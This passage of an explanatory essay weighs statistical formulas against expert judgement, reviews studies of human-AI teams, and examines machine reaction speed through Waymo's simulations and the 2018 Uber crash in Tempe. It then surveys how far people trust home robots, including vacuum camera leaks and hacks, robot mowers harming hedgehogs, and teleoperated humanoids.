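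Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, so most of what the judges contributed to the models seems to be whether each fact should raise or lower the score. Equal weights did better still. This works because changing the weights barely changes the ranking. For example, if two variables are unrelated, a score that counts the first double correlates .80 with a score that counts the second double.

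Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights do better once there are 15 or 20 cases for each variable. There were 78 patients for each test score, but only nine students for each of the facts used to predict grades. The comparison in the bottom row is less reliable than it looks, because the judges' .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

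In a study that Dawes reports, 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had asked for. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. A comparison of each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right answer for 80%, and only nine of the officers did better than that.

### Judges and bail

Most of those experts were making predictions for a researcher, and their predictions weren't used to jail anyone. Bail hearings are a harder test. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York, the law required judges to base this decision only on how likely the defendant was to turn up in court.

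Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using roughly 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, using the current charge, criminal record and age but not race. When they simulated letting the algorithm choose whom to release, the rate of missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%.

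Such simulations have a serious flaw, known as the selective-labels problem. Researchers know whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released that defendant. The algorithm would release some of the people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records can make the algorithm look better than it is, because judges see things that are missing from the records. For example, a judge might jail a defendant who announced an intention to flee, but the simulation could still count that defendant as likely to return to court.

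Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since New York cases were assigned to judges almost at random. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the algorithm selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, those with the highest predicted risk. The lenient judge actually released the other 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released. The algorithm's choices were better than the strict judges'. This method can test whom else to jail, but not whom else to release.

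The large figures are still predictions about a policy nobody had tried. They also rest on the assumption that judges should care only about avoiding missed court dates, but a judge may also consider a frightened witness or a defendant's children.

*Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 variables that US courts have consulted for over a million defendants, predicts reoffending no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind that comparison and got nearly the same result. But when they tried three other sets of defendants, the algorithms beat the people, especially when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right. Participants in the original experiment were told immediately,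 whereas real judges are not. The tie between COMPAS and the online workers therefore seems to depend on conditions that rather favoured the workers.

### The broken leg

Meehl made the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday, the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will lower the forecast to nearly zero, but the table will still give 90%.

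Meehl agreed that people can notice exceptions such as a broken leg, but replied that one should count how often they are right when they do. Exceptions that clear are rare, and experts tend to see many less obvious ones. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an expert overrules it in 20 of the 100 because they seem exceptional. If the formula was wrong in five of those 20, the expert corrects five mistakes and introduces 15 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to 70. The expert must be right in more than half of the overrides to improve on the formula.

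This is a good reply for anyone deciding whether to let loan officers overrule a credit score, because the bank can check the results within a few years. It is less helpful when exceptions are too rare for anyone to build a record of them, or so serious that missing one outweighs many correct routine decisions.

### Wrong targets and old data

A formula may accurately predict the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found an example in an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the sickest people, but its designers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from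 17.7% to 46.5%.

In terms of the error equation, this algorithm had no noise and a large bias, so it made the same mistake for everyone. The fault arguably lay with the people who chose the target, and doctors can also confuse cost with need. People can inspect and change a formula's target, which is difficult to do with a doctor's intuition, but this helps only if someone checks the target.

A milder version of the objection was that grades and diagnoses are trivial things to predict, and that experts might do better at predicting what matters in the long run. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas' predictions should get worse faster than people's. By then, critics had had 25 years to produce a counterexample.

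Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Unlike an old formula, a person might notice that the patients have changed, but people don't reliably correct a model's errors on unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study of three difficult tasks in which the cases differed from those the AI had learned from, and teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone. Recht also observes that if new cases have nothing in common with the old ones, a clinician's experience is no more useful than an actuarial table.

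### Fairness to individuals

Some people object to formulas even when they are accurate. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because he either will or won't, for personal reasons. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered similar arguments in medicine by arguing that if every patient were really unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients either, and clinical experience would be as worthless as statistics.

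Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview to find out what she was like. Dawes thought the department couldn't have learned that from an interview either. Her grades at least recorded three and a half years of her work, which seems a fairer basis than half an hour of conversation. Exceptions also hurt other applicants, because when the department admits someone with a low score for a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked into.

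Leaving the final decision to a human doesn't guarantee fairness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, some with a risk score and some without. Seeing the score lowered the probability that a judge would imprison a well-off defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for a poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%.

Dawes's reply is convincing where the only issue is which method predicts better. It doesn't fully answer Recht's point that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and that a doctor or judge with some discretion can consider things the score leaves out. A patient can reasonably want a doctor who listens, even if listening doesn't make the prognosis more accurate. People also reject algorithms that outperform them for reasons besides accuracy.

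### When experts can overrule the model

The usual compromise is to give the expert the model's answer and let the expert decide. An early test of this, described in Meehl's book, was discouraging. Fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 new students for up to an hour each and predicted their grades, and 11 of the 14 were less accurate than an equation with two variables. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making theirs still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although this result was borderline significant. Knowing the equation's prediction did help the poor predictors, who caught up with the good ones.

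*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a human made the final decision. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

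Across the pooled studies, humans and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46). One of the studies used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%.

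Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own opinion. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* supports this with its finding that forecasting ability is closely associated with the ability to detect when a model will help. This is a problem for human supervision of machines, because people are least able to tell which of a machine's answers are wrong when it is better than they are at the task.

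In medical experiments, radiologists have trusted AI advice both too much and too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. They were ordinarily about 80% accurate, but only 20% to 45% accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Another 2023 study found that radiologists gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

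In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found much the same pattern as in the earlier experiments. Those experiments had left open whether better systems would remove the average loss, because many used AI that is now old and the loss was not detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In the update, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). AI alone was significantly better than humans alone at choosing among set options, and about equal to them at creating something.

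The second of those figures is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update covers a wide range of people, many of them online workers rather than specialists, so its results don't show how a hospital's doctors compare with the newest systems.

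In the update, combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job, although that finding is exploratory. It fits Dawes's point that experts know what to look for. A doctor probably contributes more by coding the biopsy and letting a formula add up the codes than by adjusting the formula's answer.

### What the argument needs

Statistical prediction needs repeated cases. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, so it can fit a formula and will benefit from being right slightly more often. A surgeon facing a condition that nobody has described before has no past cases to base a formula on. An average is also little comfort to someone who will make a decision only once.

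It also needs a measurable outcome. Without one, a formula may still be useful for making people consistent. In 1974 the Denver police and their critics were arguing over which bullet officers should carry. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those qualities, and gave the qualities equal weight. The city adopted the bullet that scored highest, which stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people seriously. But nobody could say that the formula had predicted the right answer, because there was no right answer, only a set of aims that people had agreed on.

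Finally, the data must resemble future cases. This condition is the hardest to meet, partly because using a formula limits what its owner can learn. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain credit score never finds out which of them would have repaid, which is the selective-labels problem again. To check whether its formula still works, the bank would have to lend to a few people the formula rejects.

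## Do speed and information processing make a machine a better operator?

Speed doesn't explain why statistical rules succeed, since a clerk could work out Burgess's parole scores with a pencil. But people often expect a machine to drive a car or tidy a room better than a person because it reacts faster and takes in more information. Machines usually do both, which helps only if they also recognise what is in front of them and there is still time to act.

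### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed eleven abilities and whether people or machines were better at each. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprinted the list. Machines were rated better at five of the abilities: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculating), and doing many things at once. Those five ratings still hold, but most of the six that favoured people no longer do.

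| Ability that Fitts gave to people | Do people still have the advantage? |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | No |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Not in general: by 2011 computers could outdo people at recognising faces and reading lips, in some conditions |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Often, in physical work, but less than they did |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | No |
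| Reasoning inductively | Not clearly: machine learning consists of generalising from examples |
| Exercising judgement | Not where similar cases recur and someone can measure the outcome |

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries about the list's eleven statements. Respondents thought machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory.

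Fitts had warned in his report that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and in 1962 he called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Later critics objected that people and machines don't have fixed strengths, because giving a machine part of a job changes the part left to the person. De Winter and Dodou think the list still captures the main pattern of automation, in which machines take over the functions they perform better than people.

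Fitts also noticed that if psychologists could describe exactly how a person does something, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. So a task may stay with people only because nobody has managed to describe it. The list omits handling objects, which turned out to be one of those tasks.

### What a saved second is worth

A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second. If a machine starts braking one second sooner than a person would, it stops in about 11 metres less. At a motorway speed of 120 km/h, the difference is about 33 metres.

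Braking distance grows faster than that, because it depends on the square of the speed:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Tripling the speed triples the distance saved but multiplies the braking distance by nine. The table's dry-road deceleration of 0.92 g (0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity) is a police estimate for a Volvo SUV on an Arizona street. The wet and icy values are rough assumptions.

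| | 40 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance saved by reacting one second sooner | 11 m | 33 m |
| Braking distance, dry road (0.92 g) | 7 m | 62 m |
| Braking distance, wet road (0.5 g) | 13 m | 113 m |
| Braking distance, ice (0.1 g) | 63 m | 566 m |

On a dry street at 40 km/h, reacting one second sooner shortens the stopping distance by more than the whole braking distance. On an icy motorway it hardly matters, because a car that reacted instantly would need 566 metres to stop and one that took a second would need 599. The faster reaction would prevent a crash only if the obstacle came into view between those two distances.

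Sensors may not reach that far. The lidar on that Volvo, which measured distances with laser light, had a range of just over 100 metres. On a wet motorway, a car relying on it would hit a stationary object even if it reacted instantly. The Volvo's radar reached up to 180 metres, which would be enough in the wet but not on ice. Human and machine drivers would both have to slow down beforehand.

The same is true when something blocks the view. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h on a dry road. A driver who needs a second to react hits the child at full speed. A machine that brakes instantly still hits the child, but at about 21 km/h, so the child could well be injured rather than killed. If the machine had been passing the van at 34 km/h, it would have stopped in time.

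### Waymo's attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has tried to measure what faster reactions add. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who had requested the work or why. The researchers excluded unsuitable vehicles and roads, which left 72 crashes. They then ran 91 simulations of these crashes, each with Waymo's software in place of one human driver.

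In 52 runs, the software replaced the driver who had made the initial mistake, such as running a red light. It never crashed, because it didn't make that mistake. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without hard braking or swerving. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three runs, and the remaining 16 required an emergency manoeuvre.

For those 16 crashes, the researchers also simulated an ideal human driver, sober and always watching the hazard, using reaction times fitted to data from real drivers. This model took over from the software just as the emergency began, so it started at the same speed and in the same place. The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and the human model prevented 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%. Scanlon and colleagues attributed the difference mainly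 to earlier responses. In three of its six crashes, the human model hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact.

Faster reactions helped, but two crashes out of 16 is a small gain. Of the 84 runs that ended without a crash, 72 needed no emergency manoeuvre. Most of the benefit came from obeying the rules and slowing down early.

All four researchers worked for Waymo, which built the software, the simulator and the human model. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021), a news report on an earlier stage of the work, noted that operators were trying to convince consumers and regulators that self-driving cars would make roads safer. The design favours the machine in one respect, because humans had caused every crash in the set and the simulations therefore could not reveal mistakes that only software makes. The researchers also did not simulate failures of individual components. However, the human model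 sets a high standard for the machine. Kusano (2023) points out that no real driver can match it, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. Outside simulation, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile in a study discussed on KJZZ (2026), an Arizona radio station.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, next to Chandler. The car was the Volvo whose brakes and sensors were used in the sums above. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's output almost to the tenth of a second. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

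| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
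| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop and detected her with 3.5 seconds to spare. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Someone walking steadily across the road therefore registered as a series of different objects, most of them stationary. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met such pedestrians.

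The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The system was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash, so after the delay it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

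The delay took away the quick reactions that are supposed to be a machine's advantage. Reacting quickly is useful only if the machine is usually right about what it is reacting to. Uber's engineers couldn't count on that, and faster computers would have produced the same wrong classifications sooner.

Simpler equipment might have done better than Uber's system. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

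The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. The backup driver was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. The crash is weak evidence of how well today's robotaxis perceive pedestrians, but it shows that early detection can be useless.

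### Picking things up

Computers could out-calculate people decades before robots could clear a table. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that tasks adults find hard are often easier for machines than things toddlers do without thinking. A chess program is given the exact position of every piece, but a robot taking a mug out of a sink has to work out from camera images where the mug ends and the plate behind it begins, and the mug moves as soon as the robot touches it.

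*X2Real* (2026) notes that physical robots also have to cope with noisy sensors, unpredictable contact between surfaces, and delays between a command and the movement. Ordinary rooms also vary in too many ways to test them all. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera angle, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of the robot and objects, and table height among the factors that vary. Just four such factors with ten settings each would give 10,000 combinations.

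Until recently, most research used specialist policies, which are programs trained on demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. They can be good at tasks they have practised. In *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), a robot hand succeeded in 81.7% of attempts to pick up and place an object, almost as often (80.0%) when there were several objects to choose from, and in 63.9% of attempts at tasks such as using tools. Unfamiliar tasks are harder. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots, and the one that did best on new tasks scored 25.2% on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had trained on.

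Hidden objects cause particular trouble. None of the five policies tested in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something covered or blocked the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. The policies also failed every test that required them to track an object after it went out of sight, because they cannot use earlier observations. That resembles the fault in Tempe, where the software discarded the record of where the woman had been.

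In the past few months, researchers have shown that general AI models can operate robots well. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, let such a model command robot arms directly and adjust its actions during the task. The model had no training for the twelve tasks it was given, but it succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials and failed 15 to 20 times less often than strong specialist policies. Letting it keep a memory between attempts cut failures on a set of two-armed tasks by a factor of 4.6. In a demonstration by Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, a general model used a stored map of what it had seen to direct a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot tidied up and fetched medicine that was out of view.

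These gains seem to come from adapting and remembering, both of which Fitts had credited to people, rather than from quicker reactions. They also show that robots can handle everyday objects. But 104 out of 108 is about 96%, and at that rate a chore that required twenty such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed less than half the time. Whole chores in real homes remain harder. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, according to the company Figure, its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

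Good reasoning does not guarantee good perception either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real robots would presumably do this far less often.

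### When speed pays

Speed makes a machine a better operator when it reliably recognises what it sees and has room to act on it, which is more likely in a bounded setting. The case for more information is weaker. Uber's car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the counsellors in Minnesota knew far more about each student than the clerk did. In both cases, the difficulty was combining the information.

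On the road, steadiness probably matters more than speed or information processing. Waymo's ideal human driver reacted more slowly than the software but had only two more crashes, because it was never drunk, tired or distracted. Real drivers can't stay that steady, whereas a machine can watch in every direction for the whole journey.

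## How far do people trust machines in their homes?

People have let far more autonomous machines into their homes than onto their roads. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to its announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The sample of companies changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing editions. The previous edition, *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), gives 20.1 million for 2024, which would make the increase 70% instead of 37%.

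Of the consumer robots sold in 2024, 97% were for domestic tasks, such as vacuuming and mowing. Only 536, about one in 37,500, were for care at home. Sales are at best evidence that people rely on these robots, not that they trust them, and some of the vacuums are probably unused by now. Still, few people would buy one if they expected it to damage their home.

### Why vacuums and mowers came first

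The Swedish company Husqvarna launched a solar-powered robot mower in 1995, and the American company iRobot launched the Roomba vacuum in 2002. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 million Roombas have since worked in private homes. Early Roombas had no map of the home and covered much of the floor by bumping into things and setting off at a new angle. That was good enough, because the robot would probably clean a missed patch the next day.

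It is also easy to check whether a robot vacuum deserves trust, because anyone can see whether a floor is clean and a sceptical owner can watch the first few runs. If the vacuum fails, it ruins a cable or gets stuck under the sofa.

A vacuum is also too slow and light to do much harm by bumping into someone. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has 0.18 joules, about as much as an apple that has fallen 18 centimetres. A two-tonne car at 40 km/h has nearly 700,000 times as much. Pagliarani and colleagues list other things that can make contact harmful, including sharp shapes and stored elastic energy, but a typical vacuum has few sharp parts and stores little elastic energy.

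In early 2015, a woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on the floor when her robot vacuum sucked in her hair, and paramedics had to free her. The designers had presumably not expected it to encounter a person lying down.

Mowers are more dangerous because of their blades. A mower may travel slower than walking pace, but blade tips 10 centimetres from the centre of a disc that turns 2,400 times a minute move at about 90 km/h. Manufacturers put the blades well under the body and fit sensors that stop them when someone lifts or tilts the machine. These measures protect an adult's foot better than they protect something small enough to fit underneath.

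The best evidence of harm concerns hedgehogs, which are active at night and tend to freeze or curl up instead of running away. Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models of robot mower on dead hedgehogs in 2021. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the youngest ones, which weighed under 200 grams. Some models badly damaged the bodies while others consistently did no damage, so the harm depends partly on design. Anne Berger later collected 370 reports of hedgehogs with cuts in Germany, covering about 16 months. Nearly half of the animals died. People seldom saw what had caused the cuts, and the reports cannot show how many hedgehogs mowers injure. Some German cities, including Cologne, have since banned running robot mowers at night.

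Evidence about children is thinner. Hospitals record mower injuries under an international code that covers all powered mowers, so routine records don't show how many injuries involve robots. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest, which tests mowers with dummy limbs, has repeatedly warned parents to keep small children off the lawn while a robot is mowing. An owner who judges the mower by how the lawn looks could easily miss this risk.

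### The robot that asked for orange juice on the plant

Maha Salem and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire tested how people would respond to a household robot that, unlike a robot vacuum, asked them to do things, and whether it would matter if the robot was obviously faulty. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment, and *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) discusses the experiment's difficulties.

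Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a real house that the university uses for robot research. In the scenario, each was visiting a friend to make lunch but found only the friend's robot at home. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and carried out what they selected. For the others, it sometimes went the wrong way and got a selection wrong.

The robot then asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the visitor the password to the friend's account.

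Participants who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. The type of request mattered more than the faults, and Salem and colleagues suggested that this was partly because some requests had effects that could not be undone. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants still poured the juice.

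When asked to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot", meaning they had just followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have thought so, because nobody asked them directly.

Obeying a robot because you were told to is different from believing it knows best, so this compliance doesn't necessarily show overtrust. Trust also requires having something to lose, and the letters, the plant and the laptop all belonged to somebody else. A reviewer of the original paper raised much the same objection. Participants could also reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let them destroy anyone's real post. With 40 people split between two versions of the robot, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the faults. The result is good evidence that a low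 trust rating doesn't stop people from going along with a robot during a single visit, but much weaker evidence about what they would do at home after a month.

Washburn and colleagues got a different result in a university library, where students followed a parcel robot that stopped at a door marked as an emergency exit with an alarm. Nobody opened the door. When the robot nudged it, all three people who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning. However, the robot only beeped, and many participants did not understand what they were supposed to do, so they may have been confused rather than cautious.

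In another experiment, a robot asked students to let it into locked university housing. People on their own gave it access in 19% of trials and groups in 71%, according to *automaton we trust*, an account from Harvard's engineering school. Washburn and colleagues add that when the robot carried a box of cookies, people on their own were as likely as groups to let it in. Many of those who let it in said afterwards that they had recognised it as a security risk.

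Washburn and colleagues also suggest that overtrust may be more common at home than elsewhere, because a small robot can't do much physical damage, which gives people less reason to be wary. That seems plausible for collisions, but a small robot with a camera could still invade people's privacy.

### Cameras, leaks and hackers

Many newer robot vacuums use cameras to recognise cables, shoes and pet mess. This helps them clean better, but it also means that a networked camera moves around the bedroom.

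In December 2022 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on 15 images that Roombas had taken inside homes in 2020, including a series showing a woman on the toilet. iRobot had placed test versions of a new vacuum with employees and paid volunteers, and had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that supplies people to label data. Workers in Venezuela drew boxes around furniture and other objects so that software could learn to recognise them. Some workers then posted screenshots in private online groups, partly to ask each other for advice.

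iRobot replied that these were modified robots that it had never sold, that they carried a green sticker about recording, and that the testers had signed agreements. It stopped working with the contractor responsible. But some testers told Guo that they had never understood that people, as well as software, would look at the pictures. A customer with an ordinary Roomba was not exposed to this particular leak. The case still shows why Lee and See treated purpose as a separate ground for trust from performance.

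The hacking case involved vacuums that people had bought. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that in May 2024 strangers took control of Deebot X2 robots, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in several American cities. A lawyer in Minnesota heard broken noises from his vacuum, opened the app and saw that someone else was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began to move again, and a voice shouted racist insults through its speaker in front of his family. In Los Angeles, a hacked robot chased a dog.

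Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try email addresses and passwords stolen from other websites. That would get them into an account, but a four-digit PIN was also supposed to protect the camera. Researchers had shown publicly in December 2023 that the app checked the PIN but the company's server and the robot didn't, so an attacker who bypassed the app didn't need it. The ABC also worked with security researcher Dennis Giese to exploit a separate Bluetooth flaw. With the owner's consent, they took over a robot from outside the building and watched through its camera.

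We can't tell from two cases how often this happens, and with tens of millions of robots, the risk to any one household may well be low.

The larger difficulty for owners is that they usually can't see when a stranger is looking through a vacuum's camera, whereas they can check its cleaning by looking at the floor. The Minnesota owner found out only because the intruder made a noise.

### Humanoids and their operators

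The robots now arriving in homes have hands and head-height cameras. The best known is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and that the first American homes are due to receive it in late 2026. At first, remote operators would control it for some of the work.

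When 1X launched NEO in October 2025, it said the robot would do simple things unaided, such as opening doors, fetching objects and switching off lights. For a chore NEO hadn't learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would see through the robot's cameras and move its arms. The company said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. The software could also learn from recordings of the sessions.

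When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before its launch, a person operated it for every chore she saw, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The hardware has since improved. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands that can sense touch and control their force, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. In late October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that the robot was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

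Other companies' humanoids are hard to judge from what their makers publish. Token Runner, a little-known website, checked ten promotional videos for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three were labelled as autonomous, all from Figure, and five gave no indication either way. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes are more informative than a video, though those results also come from the seller. The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, all intended for professional use, and said that most current applications often need a remote operator.

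NEO isn't autonomous while a person is steering it. Its owner is trusting a worker they have never met, and the company that hired that worker, much as they would trust a cleaning agency. That may be reasonable, and many of Pew's respondents found the idea of a remote human watcher reassuring. But the worker who makes the robot safer around fragile objects is also a stranger who can see inside the house.

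Remote operation also makes the robot's record harder to interpret. If an operator has loaded the dishwasher fifty times without breaking a glass, the owner still knows very little about what the software will do on its first attempt. Crash records for driver assistance have the same problem. Robot owners would need to know which chores a person had done, and they may not be able to tell by watching. A researcher secretly steered the parcel robot in the library, yet when it spoke, participants were less inclined to think anyone was controlling it. Only eight people answered about the speaking version, so this is weak evidence.

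A humanoid is also heavier than a vacuum. NEO weighs about 30 kg, so a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 80 centimetres would release about 235 joules, some 1,300 times the energy of the moving vacuum. Its soft covering should reduce the injury, but the fall would still endanger a toddler underneath.

### Care of frail adults and children

The tiny sales of care robots fit the polls, in which people put care near the bottom of the list, but they don't prove that distrust is the cause. The IFR attributes the small market to the work itself, which takes place in less structured surroundings and demands more safety and reliability. Sales could therefore be low because there are no good care robots to buy.

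Experiments suggest that a friendly manner doesn't make up for a robot's mistakes. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly and used touch, but trusted it significantly less after it made a medication error. That reaction is sensible, but it depends on noticing the error. Salem and colleagues imagined a faulty robot reminding someone with dementia to take the same dose several times. Someone who relies on reminders because of dementia would struggle to notice that mistake.

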